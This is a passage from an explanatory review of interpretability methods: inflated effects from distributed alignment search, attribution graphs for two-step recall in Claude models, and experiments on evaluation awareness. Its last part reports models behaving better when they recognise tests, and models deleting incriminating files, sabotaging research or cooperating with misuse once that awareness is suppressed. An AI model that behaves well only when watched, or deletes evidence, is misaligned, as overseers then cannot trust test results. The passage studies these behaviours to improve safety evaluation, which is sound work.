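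They began with the final state at the last token, from which the model computes its answer. Patching this whole state has an effect equal to the total effect, T, because the input can affect the answer only through it. When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, patching the direction it found had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With an objective that penalised any difference from T, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

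The size of the excess was also predictable. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the change in the state and the gradient was 79.7°. For that angle, the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect. Angles measured before training predicted the largest achievable effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, except in one model family that limits the size of its logits. The direction's advantage at the final state therefore reflects the geometry of that state and the choice of objective, and is not evidence of where the model computes the answer.

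Most patches inside the network leave some pathways untouched, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the whole-state effect, G, separately at each place, meaning one region of the sentence at one layer. They covered 18,221 places in six smaller models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them (about 90%). The median difference was modest, at 0.14 T.

When the objective's target was G, the learned effects stayed close to G, but when the target was T, the median effect was 0.09 T above G, nearly as much as with cross-entropy (0.11 T). The network and the starting directions were the same, so most of the excess must come from the objective.

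Tanyel and Ayvaz considered whether another feature might be reducing the whole-state effect. In several tasks on grammatical number, the two sentences also had different nouns, which could have pushed the output the other way. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task when only the number changed. The excess also remained on new examples, because a direction can exaggerate the effect on every example in the same way.

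Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. Patching a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched place even when patching the whole state would not. Keeping all later attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the summed excess over G, but only about 10% of the summed whole-state effect.

A comparison that ranks methods by effect size favours DAS, because DAS is trained to produce a large effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. An error in the benchmark's code affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in all 90 results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

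The comparison does not overturn every striking result. Other researchers had reported a sentiment direction with an effect of 109.8%, on a scale where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and obtained 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may not exceed that of the whole state.

### What to report with a learned effect

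Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever a researcher reports the effect e of a learned direction:

1. Measure G\*, the effect of whole-state patching in its best context. This is either the effect of patching the place alone or the amount it adds when the researcher also patches one other region of the same layer, whichever is larger.
2. Report e/G\*. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
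3. If G\* is not clearly above zero but e is, do not treat e as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed, to see how much of e depends on changes in attention. The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, as it judges reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Effects are multiples of T, averaged over 100 such pairs of sentences.

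| Place | e | G\* | e/G\* | Share of e removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The word "sweet" at layer 8 has a larger whole-state effect than "cherished" at layer 10 but a smaller learned effect, so comparing only the learned effects would make "cherished" seem more important. At "I", the learned direction has a small effect even though the network passes on almost nothing there. The six models had 4,300 such places in total, with a median learned effect of 0.04 T.

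The step that adds another region matters because patching one place may have no effect unless the researcher also patches another, as with M in the AND network. But G\* adds only one region, so it can still miss an effect that requires three regions together. It can also miss an effect that passes through a region's earlier tokens, because the patch covers only the last token.

The check also measures only the size of an effect. A direction with a ratio of 1 could still be the wrong one, as v is in the three-unit network if h₃ is the right direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether effects larger than the whole state's are illusions or evidence of hidden structure.

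Some directions need less suspicion than others. Many researchers obtain a direction by subtracting the average activation on one group of inputs from the average on another, without training it to change the output. Inside the network, such directions had effects close to those of patching the whole state, as the theory predicts when the inputs differ along a single direction. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only swaps between inputs, so their results do not show how much adding or deleting such a direction would exaggerate its role.

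## Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested by several methods

An intervention gives stronger evidence when the hypothesis predicts which new answer should appear, not just that the old one should weaken. Anthropic researchers tested such a prediction on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's model from October 2024.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model may have worked this out in two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it may have associated Dallas directly with Austin, perhaps because it memorised a similar sentence in training. Both routes give the same answer, and the model could have used both.

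Correct answers to unfamiliar questions don't prove that a model reasons step by step either. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes synthetic experiments in which transformers learned to answer two-step questions unlike those in their training data, once training included a task that maps each middle item to itself. The solution they learned was a shortcut that needed only one layer and involved no step-by-step inference.

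### The attribution graph

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute for Haiku's MLP layers. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable concept. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

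In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a substitute imitates a smaller, 18-layer model. The largest substitute predicted the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or at least 80% confident, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

A substitute that is right half the time is a poor guide to any one answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study:

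1. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values from the original model's run.
2. They add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the real MLP layer.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. If feature s has activation a, and each unit of s adds w to the input of feature t, the contribution is a·w. These contributions, together with those from the error terms and the prompt's tokens, add up exactly to t's input.
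4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues then grouped related features by hand. Their "Texas" group, for example, contains features for various Texas-related contexts, such as the state's law and government, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. They chose the groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

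In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Both paths lead to a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of the answer. The researchers also noticed a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" when it is the likely next word, much as GPT-2's negative name movers do with names.

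The graph by itself rules out very few alternative explanations. The corrected substitute outputs "Austin" by construction, because the error terms correct every discrepancy with Haiku on this prompt, so the matching output is no evidence that it takes the same steps as Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a curve around one point, which can be exact there and wrong further away. The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model attended to it.

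Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses. For instance, Haiku might represent Texas without using it to answer. This is a realistic possibility. In earlier research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models correctly retrieved the middle fact, but their higher layers often failed to use it.

### Suppressing one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself, setting the features in one group to a negative multiple of their normal values and measuring the effect on the other groups and on the answer.

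Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

Suppressing "Dallas" impaired what suppressing "capital" spared, and vice versa. General damage is a poor explanation of this double dissociation.

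However, this result does not rule out a direct association. If Haiku linked Dallas straight to Austin, suppressing "Dallas" would remove the reason to answer "Austin", but the prompt would still require a state capital. The model would then name other state capitals, as it did. The drop in the "Texas" features shows that Dallas activates them, but they could be a by-product with no influence on the answer.

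Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues apply each change up to a chosen layer and block its indirect effects before that layer, so within that range its effect on other features has to match the direct effects in the graph. They acknowledge this and regard the effects on the model's output as the most important check.

Suppression also does more than remove features, because it sets them to negative values. The transcoder's features are zero or positive by design, so negative values never occur on ordinary inputs, and setting them pushes the model away from the concept. A matched control, such as suppressing an equally active but irrelevant group of features by the same multiple, would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change.

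### Putting California in place of Texas

If the answer depends on a Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland, which Haiku completed with "Sacramento", and identified a group of "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the unchanged Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

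Lindsey and colleagues report similar results for other places. Features for places that were not US states had to be injected more strongly to change the answer, and they suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism at work on this prompt.

In the notation for direct and indirect effects, this is close to Y(a, M(a')), where a is the Dallas prompt, a' is the Oakland prompt and M is the representation of the state. It is therefore a form of noising, but here the hypothesis also predicts the new answer.

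A rough calculation shows how much evidence substitution adds to suppression. Suppose general damage stops the model from answering "Austin" half the time, and the model then names one of the other 49 state capitals at random. Suppose also that suppression and substitution always work if the two-step hypothesis is true. Failing to answer "Austin" is then twice as likely under the hypothesis as under general damage, while answering "Sacramento" is 98 times as likely (1 divided by 0.5/49).

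The factor of 98 is too high, because a damaged model's answers would not be random. Suppressing "Dallas" alone made Haiku name other state capitals, and Sacramento may be one of the more likely ones. A fairer baseline is how often the model says "Sacramento" when "Texas" is suppressed and nothing replaces it. Testing several substitutions reduces this problem, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the matching capital each time.

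Substituting another state for Texas changed Haiku's answer, so the model can't have relied entirely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. For the same reason, the "Texas" features can't be a mere by-product, unless the injection opened a pathway that the model does not normally use.

It remains possible that the "California" features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question, because the names of states and their capitals often occur together. If so, the model would have a step from Dallas to Texas but no step that looks up a capital. In the original graph, the "Texas" features promoted "Austin" directly as well as through the "say Austin" group. Making the same substitution in a prompt that asks a different question would test this explanation.

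### A route that exists and a route that is the only one

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's two-step reasoning through Texas "coexists alongside" a shortcut, because their graph also contains positive connections that run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. They compare the arrangement to a coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in biological systems in which one element promotes another both directly and through an intermediate.

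The experiments can establish one route without excluding the other, as a simple example shows. Suppose the direct route adds a fixed amount to the score for "Austin", while the two-step route adds an amount to the score for the capital of whichever state the model represents. The four cases below all start with a score of 4 for "Austin".

| Direct route | Two-step route | "Austin" with Dallas removed | "Austin" with Texas removed | Texas replaced by California |
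|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Austin 0, Sacramento 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Austin 4, Sacramento 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Austin 1, Sacramento 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Austin 3, Sacramento 1 |

Removing Dallas gives the same result in every case. Replacing Texas produces "Sacramento" when the two-step route is stronger, even if a direct route also exists.

The result also depends on the strength of the injection. In the last row, the model still answers "Austin" after the replacement, but if the researcher injects California at four times its normal strength, "Sacramento" wins by 4 to 3. Success at normal strength therefore suggests that the two-step route outweighs the direct one, while needing a much higher strength shows only that some route from state to capital exists.

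A single successful substitution can support the claim that a pathway exists, but showing that it is the only pathway requires showing that blocking it completely removes the model's preference for the answer. For Haiku, this would mean setting the state features to their Oakland values and checking that the model favours "Austin" no more on the Dallas prompt than on the Oakland prompt. Any remaining preference would be ambiguous, because it could come from information about Texas that the transcoder failed to capture.

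The evidence for the direct route is also weaker than the evidence for the Texas step. It consists only of connections in the graph, while the substitution also supports the Texas step. A replication makes the direct route somewhat more credible. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe a graph for Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". That graph also contained a Texas step and paths straight from Dallas to Austin. The replication used nearly the same method, so it could share the original's errors.

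Measuring effects as probabilities can hide a second route. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes a noising test for multi-step questions that measures the fall in the right answer's probability. If two routes each raise the logit of "Austin" by 4 relative to the only alternative, the probability of "Austin" is 99.97% with both routes and 98.2% with one. Blocking one route therefore removes half of the logit advantage but lowers the probability by less than two percentage points.

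### How far the Dallas result generalises

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as proof that certain mechanisms occur, and they call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". The Dallas example is therefore weak evidence of how often Haiku reasons in two steps. The failed attempts are not evidence against two-step reasoning either, since many may be due to limits of the method.

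Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. The error terms stand for computation that nobody has interpreted, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues often found too many of them to trace the important circuits. They also note that a graph records how the model handled one prompt. It can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores facts about states in general.

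### Swapping the middle step in newer models

In July 2026, another Anthropic study tested two-step recall on many prompts and without a transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer of the model. Adding a word's direction to the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. To find the directions, they calculated

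J = E[∂(final state at this or a later token) / ∂(state at this layer and token)],

averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and multiplied it by the matrix that converts the final state into logits. Each row of the product is one word's direction. The directions come from general text, so nobody has fitted them to the answers in the experiment, as distributed alignment search does.

To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each word's direction a state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. They also tried 50 two-step prompts, each with a replacement chosen at random from the same category. The predicted answer ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with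 both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These rates do not estimate how often the models use two steps. A swap may fail because a direct route is stronger, because the swap is too weak, or because the direction for a single word does not capture the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it has computed the number of legs. The comparison tests another explanation, that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so that swapping in "ant" also swaps in some "6". In that case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

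Another experiment tested whether a concept's direction promotes one fixed answer. In prompts that named France and asked for its capital, language or continent, researchers swapped the France direction for the China direction. The model gave the correct answer for China each time, which could not happen if the direction only promoted "Beijing". Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Because these prompts name the concept, they test only the second step of recall.

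The experiment most relevant to alternative pathways found the middle concept differently. For each of 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's states over other prompts that implied the same concept, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting direction into a combination of 25 word directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance.

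| What they swapped | Trials with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part that word directions express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's word directions held at their normal values | 6% |

The remainder produced most of the 28% by changing the amounts of the relevant word directions in later layers. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented the swap from changing those amounts at any layer, most of the effect disappeared. The last 6% may come from a pathway that bypasses the word directions, or from word directions that the researchers did not hold fixed.

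They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to output. Doing this across the widest range of layers tested reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice answering were almost unaffected, but translation, summarising and sonnet writing got worse, so the removed directions are not specific to two-step recall.

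A model can represent a concept without using it for a particular task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared among the strong directions regardless of the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. So finding "Texas" inside a model would not be enough to show that the model uses it to answer.

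Research on other models supports the existence of a middle step. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-27B on puzzles made of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra", in which the country linking the two cities never appears. It reports evidence that the model infers the country and that a small set of attention heads performs most of this inference. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they would not explain what determines where those heads attend.

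*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the substitution test to a model that also processes images. Shown a Canadian flag and asked for the administrative division that contains the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After the researchers replaced the components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". They did not let the intervention select the words of the final answer.

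Across 40 such questions, changing the country could be enough to redirect the answer, but changing the capital as well gave better control. The second change should have added nothing if the first had fully replaced the country and the model had derived the capital only from the country. So either the first change left some information about the original country in place, or information about the capital also reached the answer by another route.

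## Whether awareness of being tested explains good behaviour

The Dallas experiments concerned a single fact inside a model. Safety researchers have a similar question about a much broader property, the model's awareness that it is being tested. Before releasing a model, developers place it in invented situations that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or destroy evidence. A model may resist partly because it has recognised the situation as a test, in which case the results make it look safer than it will be in use.

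Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is stated if the model writes that a scenario seems designed to test it, and unstated if it shows only in the model's activations. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Apollo saw so much stated awareness in that 2026 model that it did not reach a formal assessment in the time available.

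### The mediation question

Awareness is the mediator M, and misbehaviour is the outcome. Let Y be the share of trials without misbehaviour. There are two paths:

- Indirect path: cause → awareness → misbehaviour
- Direct path: cause → misbehaviour

The direct path covers everything that affects the outcome other than awareness of being tested, such as how strong the temptation is and what the model has learned about right and wrong. The cause can be either the scenario or the model's training, and the research question depends on which is chosen.

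| Cause | a | a' | What the total effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A recognisable test | The same temptation in real use | How much better the model behaves when tested |
| Training | The model after training | The model before it | How much training improved behaviour in tests |

The ideal experiment for this scenario would keep the test as it is but give awareness the value it would have in real use. The resulting drop in good behaviour would be the noising effect. In actual experiments, researchers lower awareness by an amount they choose, without knowing how much awareness real use would produce. This is closer to giving everyone the same prescribed dose of aspirin than to measuring Pearl's natural effects.

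### Awareness in the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is a mediator that anyone can read. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) notes that models rarely do harm when they state that they are being tested. It cites a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), for the same observation.

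This pattern does not show that the statement prevents the harm. The model may recognise the test internally, and that recognition may cause both the statement and the good behaviour. To find out whether the statement affects the behaviour, a researcher can add or remove the statement in the model's reasoning and let the model continue, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did in their study.

Deleting a model's statement that it is being tested removes only the effect that awareness has through the written text. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of trials when it is unaware of the test, in 8% when it recognises the test without saying so, and in 2% when it also says so. Deleting the statement would raise misbehaviour by 6 percentage points, although awareness as a whole lowers it by 18. The model may also recognise the test again after the deletion and rewrite the statement.

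A sentence that expresses awareness of being tested can also contain other information. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario seemed to be testing whether it would delete audit evidence. Removing that sentence also removes a reminder that deleting evidence is wrong. A matched control would replace it with a sentence that mentions the same wrongdoing but not a test.

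Stated awareness is also a poor guide to what a model represents internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer in each model, this direction separated ordinary conversations from test questions clearly better than chance. But when another model scored 3,000 answers per model for stated awareness, it gave at least 93.9% of them a zero.

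Across individual prompts, the correlation between the internal direction and the stated score never exceeded 0.19. This overstates the disagreement, because a score that is nearly always zero limits how high the correlation can be. In the model that stated awareness most often, 6.1% of answers had a nonzero score, so even a direction that ranked all of those answers above the rest would reach only about 0.41. In the model where 0.17% of answers had a nonzero score, the limit is about 0.07. The comparison with random directions is more informative, and in four of the six models the internal direction's highest correlation was below theirs.

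### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic looked for unstated awareness of being tested in Sonnet 4.5 because stated awareness had grown during training. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early snapshot (a copy saved during training) with the final model. On prompts from misalignment tests, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most.

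The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support awareness of being tested. Ten were autoencoder features, including "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, and recorded what it did.

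| Test | Stated awareness, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour after suppression | Misbehaviour of Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

The honeypots are invented tasks in which the model could, for example, delete files that incriminate it. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features on the honeypots, using vectors of the same length as those for the ten awareness features. This reduced stated awareness less than suppressing the awareness features did, and it produced no misbehaviour. The card's written account gives no result for random features on the other two tests.

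The control tested ten random features on 100 prompts each, and none of these roughly 1,000 runs showed misbehaviour. Misbehaviour on 8 or 9 prompts in 100 is therefore unlikely to be chance, even for the strongest of 14 directions. A rate of 1% is a single prompt, which is little evidence about the direction that produced it.

The random features are also a matched control for only part of the experiment, because Anthropic did not adjust the four contrastive vectors to the same length as the features. The random features therefore don't disturb the model by the same amount as those four vectors. One of the four, "testing vs. conversation", produced the card's example of a honeypot in which the model deleted the files.

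If the cause is training, Sonnet 4 can stand in for the model before that training. The total effect on the honeypots is then about 11 points, and suppressing the most effective direction removes 8 or 9 of them (73–82%). On research sabotage, the total effect is over 40 points. Each prompt there counts for 2 points, so even three cases of misbehaviour would add only 6 points, less than a sixth of the total. The apparent role of awareness therefore varies widely between tests. These shares are rough, because the two models differ in many ways and nobody set Sonnet 4.5's awareness to Sonnet 4's level. Anthropic concludes more modestly that awareness accounts for some of the improvement but not all of it.

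The early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 supports that conclusion. It said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved slightly even without steering. Suppressing awareness raised its misbehaviour more than the final model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. By the end of training, something else apparently kept the model from misbehaving when awareness was low. Features that respond to misaligned AI characters had also become less active on these tests, which is plausibly part of the direct path.

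Another experiment used 50 longer conversations in which a second model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing either "fake or suspicious content" or the fictional-scenario direction increased several kinds of misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range seen with random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

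Anthropic tested whether the features matter without steering by running the early snapshot ten times on each honeypot prompt. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown in training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. If these features are the mediator, they explain little of the variation between trials.

### Later Claude models

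Anthropic had less confidence in some of its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. It withheld full results for its blackmail, murder and financial-crime scenarios, according to a passage of the model card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often stated that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it recognised them as tests even when it did not say so.

The experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 had a better-matched control. Anthropic compared four contrastive directions for awareness with directions from neutral sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It scaled the vectors by the same rule and used the highest strength that kept garbled or odd outputs negligible.

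Only one direction, again "testing vs. conversation", clearly increased misbehaviour in the long conversations. The rate rose above unsteered Opus 4.5's but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. The other awareness directions and the neutral ones had much smaller effects. In the blackmail, research-sabotage and financial-crime scenarios, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every direction, although stated awareness sometimes fell substantially.

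Anthropic repeated the suppression on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, this made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and left the model better behaved than unsteered Opus 4.6. The summary mentions no control directions. It also describes a positive correlation between awareness and misbehaviour across the six steering conditions, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 misbehaviour tended to be higher in conditions with less stated awareness. If that description is accurate, lost awareness cannot fully explain the change in Mythos Preview's behaviour.

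Stated awareness has not risen with every new model. thezvi reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 less often mentioned being evaluated than Opus 4.5 did. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, however, Anthropic describes stated awareness as significantly higher than in earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

### What else could cause a rise in misbehaviour

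Several results count against the simplest alternative explanation, that steering increases misbehaviour by damaging the model generally rather than by reducing its awareness of being tested. Steering with random features or neutral sentence pairs had little or no effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 multiple-choice questions on practical biology while suppressing awareness, to find out whether the model was hiding its abilities. Its scores did not change significantly, so the steering did not make it worse at everything.

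Steering may still have damaged something narrower. When it led Sonnet 4.5 to delete the incriminating files, the model did not discuss the deletion at all, which Anthropic says is unusual for misbehaviour in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without weighing it, or that its reasoning had got worse. But in another transcript, with "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model trained a system on private user data while writing that this violated the policy, so it could still recognise the rule it was breaking.

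It is harder to rule out that a direction represents caution or ethics as well as awareness of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to encode ethics. However, the feature "Fake or suspicious content", which has some of the strongest effects, promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Many of the scenarios tempt the model to falsify or conceal something, so suppressing this feature could make the model worse at noticing fraud, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

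The "testing vs. conversation" direction has a similar weakness. One of its prompts describes an AI undergoing testing and the other an AI "having a conversation with a user". Steering away from the first also steers towards the second, and may make the model more eager to do what a user asks. That would fit the results for Opus 4.6, where the largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Sentences about trains do not control for this. A pair that contrasts a conversation with another kind of work, without mentioning tests, would be a stricter control.

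Research on other models suggests that such mixtures are common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering three open models towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others, and found frequent side effects that similarity between the behaviours could not explain. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features for scheming. A change in evaluation awareness after steering is therefore weak evidence that the steering direction represents awareness specifically.

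In the Sonnet 4.5 results, suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced stated awareness on the honeypots, but suppressing only some of them led to misbehaviour. Losing stated awareness is evidently not enough to make the model misbehave. Suppressing the directions that led to misbehaviour must have also changed something else, perhaps unstated awareness or caution.

Even if the directions represent awareness and nothing else, the experiments may overstate the problem for real use. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may consider whether it is being tested to help it recognise attempts at misuse. If so, it would also do this when a real user made a harmful request. In the notation above, M(a') would be about as high as M(a), so the natural indirect effect of switching from a test to real use would be close to zero, however much misbehaviour the suppression produced. thezvi remarks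 that this should not be hard to test.

### When suppression changes nothing

Suppressing awareness of being tested did not increase misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5's financial-crime test or in Opus 4.6's blackmail scenario. The models may have behaved well regardless of that awareness, which would be reassuring, or the suppression may have left enough of it to keep them behaving well.

Anthropic checked how much awareness of being tested remained in Opus 4.6 after steering. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response to the blackmail scenario and used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to interpret each one. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions suggested an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness stayed fairly high.

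This measure may overcount. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, 64% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) even if none were. But the rate fell under steering, so the measure was responding to something the steering changed. The near-zero misbehaviour in this scenario therefore can't show how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test at all.

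Steering can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that the effects vary widely between behaviours and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. When Heidari and colleagues steered open models towards the "real user" side, the models' stated awareness of being tested did not fall consistently, because it was already close to zero.

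Changing the prompt as well as the activations may remove more awareness than changing the activations alone. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, removed signs of testing from 200 prompts that had caused high awareness in small open models, and also steered against awareness. Together, the two changes altered the models' behaviour in an average of 70.58% of cases, more than either did alone. This could mean that awareness affects behaviour by two routes, but the result would be the same if there were one route and each change only partly blocked it. Either way, steering alone left some of the effect in place.

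### Experiments that would separate the explanations

More realistic tests avoid the problem of mixed directions because they change the scenario and leave the activations alone. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic asked models working in its own codebase to write a classifier for a use they were meant to dislike, then checked whether they secretly made it worse. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never did, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 0.8% of trials. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well even in the 95% of trials where it did not state that it was being tested, so its good behaviour here did not depend on stating this. However, the task could reveal little difference because even the older model's sabotage rate was only 0.8%.

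In an earlier commentary, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi makes the related argument that the model's behaviour also improved on tests it could not have known were tests, because they could easily have been real requests. This is good evidence for a direct path from training to behaviour, but it does not show how large its effect is in the extreme scenarios, which are the hardest to make realistic.

Another approach is to train models that differ only in awareness. If two copies had the same values and only one could recognise tests, any difference in their behaviour during a test would be due to awareness. But training rarely changes one thing at a time, and the two snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 differed in much else. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, so they can check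 whether suppressing awareness brings that behaviour back. This tests the suppression method, but it can't establish how much of Claude's good behaviour depends on awareness, because the dependence in Hua's models comes from deliberate training.

Two further experiments would address the explanations that remain. To find out whether a direction represents ethics, researchers could suppress it and ask the model whether various actions are wrong, using questions that clearly do not test its own conduct. If its judgements got worse, impaired ethical judgement could explain the rise in misbehaviour without any loss of awareness. Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, adding the awareness direction in a realistic scenario where the model sometimes misbehaves. A fall in misbehaviour would show that the direction can produce good behaviour as well as help to maintain it, although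 adding a direction that represented caution would have the same effect. Heidari and colleagues added an awareness direction to four open models, and the average score for stated awareness of being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, but they did not measure whether the models behaved better.

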